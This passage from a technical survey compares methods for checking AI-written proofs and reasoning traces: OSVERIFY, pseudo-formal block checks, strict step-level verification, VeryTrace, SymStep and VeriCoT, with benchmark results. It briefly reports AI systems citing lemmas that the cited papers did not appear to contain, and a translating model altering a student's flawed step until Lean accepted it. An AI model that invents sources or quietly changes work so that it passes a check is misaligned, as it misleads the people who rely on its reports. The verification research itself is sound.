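How serious an error is can be a matter of judgment. In one published example, GPT-5 reported a sign error in a geometry proof that had received full marks. The researchers agreed and suggested a score of 5 or 6, although the error canceled out and did not affect the final construction. They were also assessing the output of their own method. Their review could not reveal errors that both the graders and the models had missed.

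Hard2Verify has similar problems, despite its rounds of review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* rechecked the benchmark's labels and changed five of the 42 valid solutions to invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes. Four contained a false step. The fifth left out half of the argument, an upper bound whose proof takes more than a page in the official solution.

One of the false steps was the claim that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across, leaving parallel strips. A counterexample has one wide rectangle as its top half and two squares side by side as its bottom half. The cut between the squares stops in the middle of the original rectangle. Only the two squares have a corner there, because the point lies partway along the side of the wide rectangle. The condition therefore holds,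 but the pieces are not parallel strips. The rest of the proof relied on strips, so it failed.

### OSVERIFY: proposing errors, then confirming them

Under the pessimistic rule, a single false alarm is enough to reject a correct proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* introduced OSVERIFY in October 2026, a method that checks each alarm before acting on it. The idea is that confirming an error is easier than finding one, because it requires answering only one question about a known place in the proof instead of searching the whole proof.

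The search starts by building a binary tree of text spans, with the complete solution as the root. A model splits the solution into two consecutive parts at a suitable boundary, then splits each part in the same way. It stops at a set depth or when a part is too simple to divide. The main tests used a depth of two, which gives at most seven spans: the whole solution, its two parts, and the two parts of each.

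For each span, a model called the proposer receives the problem, the full solution and the span to focus on. It lists possible errors in that span and explains how each could invalidate the solution. It can err on the side of reporting too many possible errors because its reports alone are not enough to reject anything.

A second model call, the validator, receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is not real, real but minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. OSVERIFY collects 16 judgments for each proposed error and calculates the share that are "substantial". The solution's score is the highest share for any proposed error, and OSVERIFY rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold. This keeps the pessimistic rule that one error is enough to reject a solution, but applies it only to confirmed errors.

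The proposer can report that the answer as a whole is incomplete only when it examines the root. This category covers answers that omit a required case, give a bound without proving it is the best possible, or list solutions without proving there are no others. The instructions turn it off for smaller spans, because part of a proof will naturally look incomplete. The proposer can still report a case missing from a local argument. But it would look for the solution x = 0 of x² = 3x mainly when checking the whole trace, and by default OSVERIFY makes only one such check at the proposal stage. The paper reports that repeating the search at the root can find more errors.

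#### Losing few valid proofs

OSVERIFY's objective fits research, where valid proofs are rare and experts have little time to read invalid ones. It aims to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping the share of valid proofs it loses below a limit τ:

maximize P(reject | invalid), subject to P(reject | valid) ≤ τ

This objective translates directly into reading time. Let p be the share of candidate proofs that are valid, r the share of invalid ones rejected, and m the share of valid ones lost. For each valid proof that gets through, experts have to read an average of

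1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − m))

proofs. Suppose 5% of the candidates are valid and the verifier loses 5% of those. If it rejects 38% of the invalid proofs, experts read about 13 proofs for each valid one they find. At 70% they read 7, and at 90% they read 3. Without a verifier they would read 20.

Those three rejection rates are close to the paper's results on Putnam100, a set of solutions to problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition. The table gives the share of invalid proofs each method rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid ones. FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to 20 research problems from the First Proof project. The researchers chose a fairly weak verifier, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems beyond a model's ability.

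| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole-proof check | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| 16 checks, any alarm rejects | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 16 checks, adjustable voting threshold | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVERIFY | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVERIFY with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means that the method rejected too many valid proofs, so the researchers replaced it with a rule that accepts everything. Rejecting a proof if any of 16 checks raised an alarm almost always failed in this way, as one would expect, since each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The result depends on the verifier, though. With GPT-5-mini, the same rule rejected 82.9% of the invalid Hard2Verify proofs without rejecting a valid one, but it failed on the other two sets. This rule is the simple form of pessimistic verification, and the paper does not report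 results for the progressive form.

On Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, voting did no better with 64 whole-proof checks than with 16. When both methods used about 128,000 tokens per proof on Putnam100, voting rejected 41.4% of the invalid proofs and OSVERIFY rejected 86.2%. OSVERIFY uses a lot of compute, however. In the standard setting, it used about 187,000 tokens per Hard2Verify proof, roughly half of them for validation.

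The 5% limit is coarse because each dataset has few valid proofs. Putnam100 has 50, Hard2Verify has 37 after the relabeling and FirstProof-Eval has 35, so a method can wrongly reject at most two, one and one of them, respectively. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for scoring. In a fairer trial, they set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVERIFY then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while the threshold for voting was so strict that voting rejected nothing.

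The trained validator's result on Putnam100 needs particular caution. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,687 proposed errors, mostly from other Putnam problems, and rewarded it for distinguishing substantial errors from the rest. In Putnam100, every valid proof is an official solution and every invalid one was written by a model, so the validator might have learned to recognize the style of official solutions. Training brought no gain on Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the proofs. The researchers give another explanation for this, which is that the untrained validator already confirmed almost every error the proposer could find. Training did help somewhat on FirstProof-Eval, which includes both human and model proofs, probably in both its valid and invalid groups.

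The separate validation stage seems to account for much of OSVERIFY's advantage. On FirstProof-Eval, the researchers compared how well gpt-oss-120b ranked whole solutions and proposed errors. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. However, the labels for the proposed errors came from GPT-6 Astra, so the two figures were measured against different standards. Splitting also helped, as deeper trees caught more invalid proofs, with most of the gain reached by depth two.

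#### Research papers

The researchers also ran OSVERIFY with stronger, closed models on 11 preprints from OpenAI, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. In all 11, it found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed them. The main results remained valid after revision. In another paper, a proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, OSVERIFY found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed.

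For such papers, knowing where an error is located is more useful than a verdict. A strict rule would have rejected all 11 preprints, although every main result could be saved. The method found real mistakes in research-level work, but it is unclear how much splitting contributed, because the paper does not report what the same models found when they read each preprint from start to finish. It also does not report how many mistaken objections the experts had to read.

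### Does the verifier need the whole proof?

OSVERIFY keeps the full solution in every prompt to avoid spurious failures from lost context. The two studies the paper cites on this risk are about fact-checking, not proofs.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) studied systems that rewrite a text as short claims, search for evidence on each and combine the verdicts. One text said that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, would depend on several factors. Splitting it produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out what the factor affects. The researchers examined texts that a verifier had judged correctly as a whole but wrongly after splitting, and found four kinds of fault: missing context, vague wording, needless fragments and changed meaning.

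The effect of splitting depended on the verifier. On claims from Wikipedia, the method that produced the most pieces raised a weak verifier's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger one's from 80.0% to 71.1%. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which short claims are easier to check but each adds some noise, and a strong verifier gains too little from the easier task to make up for the noise.

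The second study is less relevant to lost context. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of claims in model-written biographies of 500 people that Wikipedia supported. The same biographies received different scores depending on how the researchers split them into claims. One method, based on grammar, turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". This shows that splitting can introduce errors, but the study did not compare checks with and without the surrounding text. Wanner and colleagues also point out that such scores cannot account for information that a text leaves out. Local checks of a proof have the same difficulty with a missing case.

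Both studies had systems rewrite the text as new sentences, whereas OSVERIFY cuts it into exact excerpts. This avoids changing a sentence's meaning by rewording it, but can still separate a symbol from its definition. The studies make the worry about context plausible, but neither tested it on proofs.

More context is not always better, either. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims raised the F1 score by 0.0625 on one dataset when each piece came with its own evidence, but barely changed the score when every piece came with the same evidence for the whole claim. If the same is true of proofs, giving a verifier the right premises may matter more than giving it the whole proof.

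The OSVERIFY paper does not report a version that hides the rest of the proof, but one experiment comes close. It combines OSVERIFY's validator with Barkallah and colleagues' method, which rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each block alone. On Hard2Verify, with at most 5% of valid proofs rejected, repeated runs of the block method rejected 89.6% of invalid proofs, and adding the validator raised this to 94.4%. OSVERIFY's own proposer, which always sees the full solution, reached 84.7%.

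The difference was larger when the methods were not allowed to reject any valid proof. The block method alone then rejected nothing, because it always raised some false alarms, but with the validator it rejected 92.6%. So the isolated checks found plenty of real errors, and a validator that saw the full proof could filter out the spurious ones. The evidence is weak, with only 37 valid proofs, but it suggests that a verifier needs the whole proof more for confirming an error than for finding one.

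## Rewriting a proof as blocks that can be checked alone

The block method in the last experiment comes from Barkallah and colleagues at Stanford, who call the rewriting Pseudo-Formalization and the separate checks Block Verification. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are easy to check because every symbol has one meaning and every lemma lists its assumptions. Pseudo-formal proofs also list assumptions, but they are written in ordinary language, so they can use theorems and techniques missing from formal libraries.

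### Modules and inherited assumptions

A pseudo-formal proof is a sequence of modules. Each module is one block, with a set of premises, a conclusion, and a proof that the conclusion follows. The premises here are the module's own definitions and assumptions, such as "x > 0". If the proof also uses the conclusion of another module, a graph records this with an arrow from the module that uses the result to the module that supplies it. (These arrows run the opposite way from those in Ana's graph.)

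A module can also use the premises of all its ancestors in the forest of inherited assumptions. For example, if a section of a proof begins "let S be a vector space", every lemma in that section can use S without defining it again.

In this format, the incomplete solution to x² = 3x might look like this:

| Module | Premises | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | x is real and x² = 3x | x = 3 | By Propositions 1 and 2 |
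| Proposition 1 | Those of the theorem, and x > 0 | x = 3 | Divide both sides by x |
| Proposition 2 | Those of the theorem, and x < 0 | Contradiction | x² is positive and 3x is negative |

Both propositions inherit the theorem's premises, and the theorem's proof uses both. That proof is valid only if the conditions x > 0 and x < 0 cover every real solution. In the original trace, the verifier had to infer this requirement. The rewritten proof states both conditions explicitly, but the verifier must still detect that they leave out 0.

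### From translation to verdict

For competition problems, the translation prompt allows three levels: the theorem, propositions and lemmas. The prompt also includes instructions to keep the original wording where possible and not to repair the proof. In separate calls, the model then compares each module with the original, checking for claims that have become stronger or weaker and arguments that were dropped or added. If it finds any, it rewrites the proof. After three attempts, the method uses the latest usable version even if some discrepancies remain.

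The verifier then checks each module given the premises it inherits and the statements, but not the proofs, of the modules it invokes. These checks are conditional, so they can all run in parallel.

Barkallah and colleagues illustrate this with a solution to problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early result shows that a set S of numbers cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign, which doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The block for the later lemma put the earlier statement next to the argument that misused it, and the verifier rejected the lemma. A reader of the original solution would have had to remember the exact wording of the earlier result or look it up.

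The calibrator, the model call that filters the error reports, receives the original proof along with the reports and the rewrite. On competition problems it also grades every step of the original, and it can add errors that the block checks missed. So the method's last step is to read the whole proof, starting from a list of suspected errors.

The complete process runs up to eight times under the pessimistic rule.

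### How much text each check has to read

Barkallah and colleagues also prove a theorem about the length of these checks. It applies to what they call good pseudo-formal proofs, in which the premises, conclusion and proof of each module are at most L characters long and no module has more than D ancestors in the forest. L and D must stay the same however many modules the proof has.

A module then inherits premises from at most D others. It can invoke at most L others, since naming each one takes at least one character. Each of these modules adds text of length on the order of L, so the text for one check is at most a constant times

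L × (L + D + 1)

characters. The number of modules does not appear in this bound. If a proof grows from 100 modules to 1,000, the verifier needs ten times as many checks, but the limit on the length of each check stays the same. A verifier that reads the whole proof in one call needs a context that grows with the proof.

The theorem connects this to language models through an earlier result by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can imitate any fixed procedure with a limited running time if it writes out enough intermediate steps. Barkallah and colleagues assume that the procedure for checking one module takes time proportional to the length of its input. Under this assumption, one transformer of fixed size can perform all the checks.

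The bound is loose. With L = 1,000 and D = 2, it allows about a million characters per check, because it covers a module that invokes a thousand others, though real modules invoke far fewer. On Hard2Verify, the average check did not get longer as solutions got longer.

The theorem covers only how much the verifier reads, so the verdicts could still be wrong. It also assumes that someone has already put the proof into this form, which can be hard. If a proof splits into 500 cases, its last module has to invoke all 500 unless other modules first combine them into groups. In research mathematics, a definition may depend on several others that the module would also have to include. The practical reason to keep checks short is the evidence that models judge long inputs less reliably.

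### Olympiad solutions and published papers

The main tests used only GPT-5.4 mini, both for the block method and for the baseline, which reads the whole proof in one call. On Hard2Verify, both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. It also caught more of the faulty proofs, although its precision in rejecting whole proofs was not always higher.

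Eight runs of the block method over the 200 solutions cost $264, compared with $30 for eight runs of the baseline, which reads the whole proof. One run of the block method therefore cost slightly more than eight baseline runs. Barkallah and colleagues reply that the baseline cannot match the block method through extra readings. About half of the $264 went on rewriting the proofs and checking the rewrites, and about a third on the block checks.

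A harder test, ArxivMathGradingBench, has 100 mathematics papers with 109 known errors. Each paper's authors later posted a corrected version with a note about the mistake, and the verifier receives the uncorrected version. In one note, the authors explain that a lemma's proof had ignored one of two equations and that they no longer know whether their main result is true. Another paper had a calculation error that left its main results unchanged.

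Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors. The block method found more of them than the baseline and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Some of those unmatched objections may have been right, since authors list only the mistakes they know about. The scoring may also give too much credit, because it compares only locations. If the author corrected Theorem 1, any objection to a step in its proof counts as a match, even if the objection is wrong. When the researchers required the verifier to name the same theorem or lemma as the author, the block method's lead grew.

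On 35 of the papers, the block method also did better than the baseline with both the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and the larger GPT-5.4.

### Referee reports from First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research. The organizers released the first ten questions in February 2026, while the answers were still encrypted (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). For the second batch, in June, they ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 experts to referee the 39 resulting proofs, with two or three referees for each. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that an error called for minor revisions if the referee would trust any specialist to fix it without a second review, and for major revisions or rejection otherwise.

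The referees often found proofs that were very detailed in the routine parts and hurried at the hardest step. On a problem about weighted sums of coin tosses, two systems based their proofs on lemmas they attributed to published papers, but the papers did not appear to contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of these lemmas. A conditional check that accepts cited results would have passed the steps that used the false lemma.

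Barkallah and colleagues turned these reports into FirstProofGradingBench. (Mohammed Abouzaid, an organizer of First Proof, is also an author of the paper.) They dropped the system with the most errors and kept proofs that the referees had unanimously rated essentially flawless or unanimously sent back for major revisions. This left 16 proofs, three correct and 13 flawed, with 24 errors between them. To get credit, a verifier must explain what each error is as well as where it occurs. One proof, for example, states its central claim, a reversal of certain relations between geometric spaces, without any calculation or argument.

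They used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, and gave both methods web search. The verifier had to look up each cited theorem, check its conditions against the proof one by one, and try to find a counterexample. Both methods also checked at the start whether the proof addressed the assigned problem. In a single run, the block method found 66% of the referees' errors and the baseline 54%, with almost the same precision (0.77 and 0.76). Further runs raised the block method's share to 71% but barely raised the baseline's.

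With 24 errors, a difference of 12 percentage points is about three errors. Another model call decided whether the verifier's objection matched the referees', and these decisions were not very reliable. The researchers reviewed eight of the matches credited to the block method and disagreed with two. The result agrees with the larger tests, but it could not establish the advantage alone. There were only three correct proofs, so the test also gives little information about false alarms.

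AI systems have kept improving since then. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, the best of five systems passed nine of the ten problems. The project had changed its grading scheme, so this result cannot be compared directly with those from June.

### Explicit premises or local checks?

Unlike a single reading, the block method restates the proof with explicit premises, checks the pieces separately, and has a calibrator review the reports. Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on Hard2Verify with these parts removed or replaced in turn.

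| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Best balance of precision and recall |
| No comparison of the rewrite with the original | Slightly below the full method |
| Rewrite, then one check of the whole proof | Above the baseline, below the full method |
| Rewrite and block checks, but no review of the reports | Below the baseline |
| No rewrite, each original step checked with the whole solution in view | Fewer false alarms per error found, but many more misses |
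| No rewrite, each original step checked alone | Far below every other version |

The third row is the best evidence that rewriting helps by itself. In that version, the model received both the original solution and the rewrite and looked for errors in a single call. It beat the baseline at every setting without any local checks.

Checking each original step did not work as well as checking the rewritten blocks. The two methods took about the same number of calls, since the solutions averaged 9.3 original steps and 9.9 blocks. But when the checker could see the whole solution, checking the original steps took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the baseline found in one call. Splitting a trace helped more in the Graph of Verification tests, but those used older models.

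The full method beat the version with a single check, so block checks did improve on the rewrite alone. But this gain depended on the calibrator. Without its review, the block reports gave worse results than an ordinary reading of the whole proof, presumably because many of them were about harmless omissions or faults that the rewrite had introduced. The scoring may also have contributed. Hard2Verify counts accumulation errors as wrong, but conditional checks pass them. The calibrator normally marks these errors when it grades the original proof, so removing its review could have lowered the score even if every block report was right.

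These comparisons do not isolate the effect of explicit premises. Rewriting a proof takes a lot of computation, and the rewrites alone used more than twice as many output tokens as the baseline's complete readings. A model that reads both the original and a careful restatement sees the argument twice, which might help even if the restatement listed no premises. The versions that checked original steps had no calibrator, so part of the full method's lead over them may come from that final review. A fairer test would give those versions a calibrator and compare the rewrite with an equally long restatement that leaves the premises implicit.

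The parts probably work together. Rewriting a proof with explicit premises makes errors easier to find, and separate checks find more of them, but someone still has to compare the reports with the whole original, as OSVERIFY's validator did.

### Strict step-level verification

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, keeps the original proof but makes the verifier state what each step relies on. The verifier, a model working as an agent, starts by trying to write out each step in more detail rather than by looking for errors. It must keep the same conclusion and line of argument. If it cannot do this, the step may have a gap.

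For each step with conclusion a, the agent lists three kinds of support. Γ contains statements from the proof that still apply at that point, Σ contains nontrivial results from outside the proof, and T contains routine facts such as the rules of arithmetic. The step is valid if

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a

which means that a follows from Γ and Σ with the help of T. In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, one step goes from "a² is even" to "a is even". Γ contains the facts that a is an integer and that a² is even. Σ contains the theorem that an integer with an even square is itself even, and T is empty. Any result in Σ needs a proof or a precise source, and the agent has to explain why it applies.

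Every step starts as open. The agent marks it as verified once the detailed version is complete and every outside result has support. To mark a step as flawed, the agent must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, then check whether the objection is real or only a quibble about wording. If the objection fails, the step becomes open again. The agent can also split a step that contains too much.

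The agent accepts a proof only if every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts, so it can reject a proof because of a gap even if it never finds a false statement. Most of the verifiers described so far instead accept a proof unless they find an error.

#### Results on 21 research proofs

Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-generated proofs of problems from the first batch of First Proof. Experts had judged 11 to be valid and 10 invalid. Every method used GPT-5.4, sometimes through Codex, OpenAI's agent software. A method got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The figures are averages over three trials.

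| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, Codex | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence, Codex | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent was the only method that caught every invalid proof, while the whole-proof checks caught about eight. But Sun's comparison also includes a simpler agent that checked each proof sentence by sentence, using the same procedure for confirming flaws but no lists of support. Both agents judged 18 proofs correctly. With the lists, the agent caught one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one. The lists did not improve accuracy on this small set, so the results do not support Sun's claim that these constraints are indispensable.

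The invalid proof that all the other methods accepted was an answer to question 7, which is about symmetries of certain geometric spaces. The proof relied on the claim that a two-sheeted covering of a space always has twice the compactly supported Euler characteristic of the space itself. This is false for the infinite spaces in the proof. The claim looked like a standard theorem, so a verifier that did not require a source could easily accept it.

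Sun then ran the agent ten times on a shortened version of this proof. The agent refused to accept the faulty step in nine runs and passed it in one. When it called the step flawed, it did so because the claim contradicted other statements in the proof, not because it had found out why the claim was false. Such a contradiction is a poor reason to reject a step here, since a proof by contradiction is meant to arrive at conflicting statements.

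#### Valid proofs that relied on conventions

The agent failed to verify three valid proofs because they did not state assumptions that specialists take for granted. Two were answers to question 10, which involves a positive semidefinite matrix. Such a matrix may have zeros on its diagonal, but the proofs divided by the diagonal entries. Experts in the area assume that these entries are positive, as they are in typical applications. The third, another answer to question 7, assumed that a group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. This assumption is customary for that problem, but not all such groups are linear.

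Whether these rejections count as mistakes depends on how the verifier is used. An author could answer each rejection by adding one sentence. But if experts read only the proofs the verifier accepted, they would miss three sound proofs out of 11.

When Sun supplied the missing assumption about linearity and a reference solution, the agent verified the third proof. In a successful run on this proof, the agent used the dependency graph to split one large step into smaller ones and found that all the remaining open steps depended on closing two gaps. It then declared one step flawed because of a published theorem, but reread the source and realized that the theorem was about a different object. Once it had closed the two gaps, the later steps followed.

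The agent closed the second gap with its own short argument from known results. Its instructions forbid replacing the author's reasoning with a different proof, but the difference between explaining a compressed step and supplying a missing one is not always clear. An agent that is good at filling gaps may therefore accept a proof that its author never completed.

The test set is also public, so the models may have been trained on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 cases right when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects that its training data included First Proof material. Sun discarded runs of the other methods if the project's name appeared in their logs, but this would not show whether GPT-5.4 had been trained on the material. If Gemini's result is not due to leakage, a well-worded request to a stronger model did better than the whole procedure.

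### Translations that repair or add errors

Rewriting a proof can introduce an error or hide one. Suppose the original solution to x² = 3x assumes x > 0, but the rewriter drops that premise from Proposition 1. Dividing by x is then unjustified, so the block check reports an error that the original does not contain. The calibrator can find the assumption in the original and dismiss the report.

Suppose the rewriter instead adds the premise that x is not zero to the theorem. All three modules are then correct, because 3 is the only nonzero solution. The block checks find no errors, so the calibrator has nothing to investigate. To detect this repair, a verifier has to compare the new theorem with the original proof or the question.

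For competition problems and published papers, the calibrator can report errors that no block check raised. In the First Proof test, it could only accept or dismiss block reports, and to dismiss one it had to quote the passage of the original proof that supplied the missing reasoning. That test also used a single rewrite for all runs, so a silent repair would have affected every run.

Barkallah and colleagues made the translation stricter to compensate. If the original asserts a claim without proof, the module's proof must repeat the assertion or be the single word "None". The rewriter also may not merge separate steps of the original, because merging can hide an error. A further check compares the complete rewrite with the complete original to look for missing definitions, altered conditions and dropped citations.

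It is unclear how often silent repairs happen. On Hard2Verify, removing the comparison between rewrite and original did little harm. This could mean that unfaithful rewrites are rare, that the comparison misses most of them, or that the calibrator makes up for them.

Incorrect steps, the ones a checker needs to catch, seem more likely to be translated unfaithfully. In *LeanSide* (2026), a related system that translates students' proofs into Lean, experts judged that 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps were translated unfaithfully. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the translated statement, and the model revised it until Lean accepted it. This removed the mistake, although the model had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. Other translations turned a vague step into a stronger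 claim than the student had intended.

Pseudo-formal proofs do not have to compile, so the first kind of pressure is absent. The second may remain, because the prompt requires every statement to be unambiguous and the original proof may be ambiguous. Barkallah and colleagues propose training models to write their proofs in modules from the start. No translation would then be needed, and any missing premise would be one the model left out when it wrote the proof.

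## Steps translated into code or formal logic

A pseudo-formal proof still needs a model to judge each block. If a model translates the steps into code or formal logic instead, an ordinary program can do the local checks. The program will reject 12 + 5 = 18 even if the line looks plausible. But it checks only the translation, so its result is no use if the translation differs in meaning from the trace.

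Formal languages also expose hidden premises. If a model translates the solution to x² = 3x into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference, Lean rejects the last step because there is no proof that x is not 0. But a translator that adds this as a premise would hide the error, as with a pseudo-formal rewrite.

### VeryTrace: running the steps that a program can run

*VeryTrace*, presented at a workshop of the ICML conference in 2026, translates a trace into a small language with four kinds of step.

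| Step | Content | Check |
|---|---|---|
| COMPUTE | A calculation, such as total = notebooks + pens | A program runs it and compares the result with the trace |
| ASSUME | A fact from the context of the question | A model checks that it is consistent with the context |
| DEDUCE | An inference by a named pattern, such as "A implies B, and A is true, so B is true" | A model checks it against the listed premises |
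| CONCLUDE | The final answer | A model assumes all earlier claims and checks that the answer follows |

Every step lists its premises, and a program rejects the trace if a step cites a later step or the reasoning is circular. After every step, the verifier also tests constraints, such as a rule that a robot must never enter a certain cell. A program tests the constraints written as formulas, and a model judges the rest.

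The translation has two stages. First, a model reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. Then a model translates the trace. The stages are separate because a model that has seen the trace might leave out a constraint that the trace violates. But in the second stage, the model must also add any further assumptions it finds in the trace. If the solution to x² = 3x assumed that x is not 0, that assumption could become part of the context. It could also pass the check on ASSUME steps, because it is consistent with the equation, even though nothing in the question supports it.

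The language has no pattern for proof by cases, and the researchers list adding one as future work. A model therefore has to judge whether the cases for x² = 3x cover every real number, as it would without the translation.

When the verifier finds an error, the original model revises its trace, for up to five rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the model alone, by the better of two other prompting methods (one of them Natural Program), and by VeryTrace. In the kinship problems, the task is to work out how two people in a story are related.

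| Model | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 / 6.7 / 26.7 | 8.7 / 13.7 / 36.3 | 36.7 / 44.0 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 53.3 / 73.3 / 80.0 | 40.0 / 50.0 / 78.0 | 27.0 / 41.0 / 48.7 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 83.3 / 86.7 / 90.0 | 60.3 / 70.0 / 89.3 | 36.0 / 70.3 / 70.0 |

The Thinking model did all the translating and auditing, so the first two rows partly reflect help from a stronger model. In the last row, which is a fairer comparison, VeryTrace had a large lead in planning, solved one more of the 30 AIME problems than the next best method, and had no advantage in kinship.

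This pattern matches how much of the checking a program could do. The program handled 80.7% of the checks on COMPUTE steps for AIME and 2.8% for kinship. When the researchers replaced the program's checks with model audits, the AIME score fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, no better than the model alone. The planning score fell from 82% to 77% on the largest grids but hardly changed on the smallest.

The researchers also tested the verifier by itself on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, where it accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. These school problems are mostly arithmetic, which a program gets right, so most of the verifier's mistakes probably came from the translation or the model audits.

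### Checking each claim against everything accepted so far

VeryTrace checks a deduction against its listed premises. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests it against every deduction accepted so far. In one of its puzzles, Adam, Beth and Chris each have a different job. A model correctly worked out that Adam is the engineer, Beth the doctor and Chris the teacher, but its final answer swapped Adam's and Chris's jobs.

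With SymStep, the model outputs one deduction at a time in a fixed format, and a program keeps a grid of the values still possible for each person. If the model outputs that Adam is the engineer, the program removes the other jobs from Adam's cell and removes "engineer" from everyone else's. If this leaves a cell with only one value, the program fills it in and continues eliminating. A later claim that Adam is the teacher fails because "teacher" is no longer in Adam's cell.

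A verifier that sees only a step's premises can miss such a conflict. In the puzzle, Adam is neither the doctor nor the teacher, so he must be the engineer. Suppose the model reaches this conclusion but later misreads the clue "Adam is not the teacher" as "Adam is not the engineer" and concludes that he is the teacher. Conditional checks pass both inferences because each follows from its premises, although Adam cannot have two jobs. The shared grid exposes the contradiction, which means that a premise is false or an earlier check missed a bad inference, but the grid does not show which claim is wrong.

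SymStep guarantees only that the accepted claims are consistent with each other. The grid starts with every value marked possible and does not contain the clues, so the program cannot check whether a claim follows from them. If the model begins by guessing that Chris is the engineer, the program accepts the guess and later rejects the correct deduction that Adam is. A consistency check would also pass "x = 3 is the only solution" in the trace about x² = 3x, because nothing in the trace contradicts it.

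Claude Haiku solved 12 of 14 puzzles with SymStep and none with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The zero may be unreliable, because Usmanova and colleagues traced similar zeros for a stronger model to a program that had misread its answers. Haiku solved all 14 when SymStep also gave a hint after each step, pointing to the unfilled cell with the fewest possible values left. On six of the puzzles, hints alone led to a solution every time, while checks alone did so 72% of the time. The failures with checks alone happened because the model got stuck, not because of contradictions. The results therefore show that the grid helps guide a model, but they are weak evidence about whether it helps catch errors.

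#### VeriCoT

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir et al., 2025) tests each step for both consistency and logical support. A model translates the step into first-order logic, and the solver Z3 determines whether the accepted statements imply it, contradict it or do neither. If neither, a model looks for a supporting premise in the source document or in common sense, and Z3 runs again with that premise added. For example, the step "Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023" needs the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

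One trace checked by VeriCoT is about whether certain channels in cell membranes can deliver drugs. According to step 2, the channels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). According to step 3, large drug molecules can pass through gap junctions, which contain these channels. The conclusion in step 4 is that the channels let large drug molecules through. That looks reasonable to a reader who sees only step 3, but it conflicts with the limit in step 2. VeriCoT found the contradiction after adding the premise that large drug molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

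| Dataset | Traces that passed | Correct answers among these | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Most traces failed VeriCoT's check, including many with correct answers. The most common reason was an unsupported claim, but some steps could not be translated. One such step was "there might be jurisdictional implications", because VeriCoT's logic cannot express possibility. The trace passed once the model removed this unnecessary remark.

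The table compares only final answers, so it cannot show how many faulty arguments passed. Passing depends heavily on the premises that the model adds. Without them, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. A model acting as judge accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises, so a false premise could still support a false step. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

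#### The cost in parallelism

A shared store makes checking sequential because its contents depend on earlier verdicts. SymStep handles one deduction per turn. VeriCoT also translates in order, since each translation reuses the vocabulary of the previous ones.

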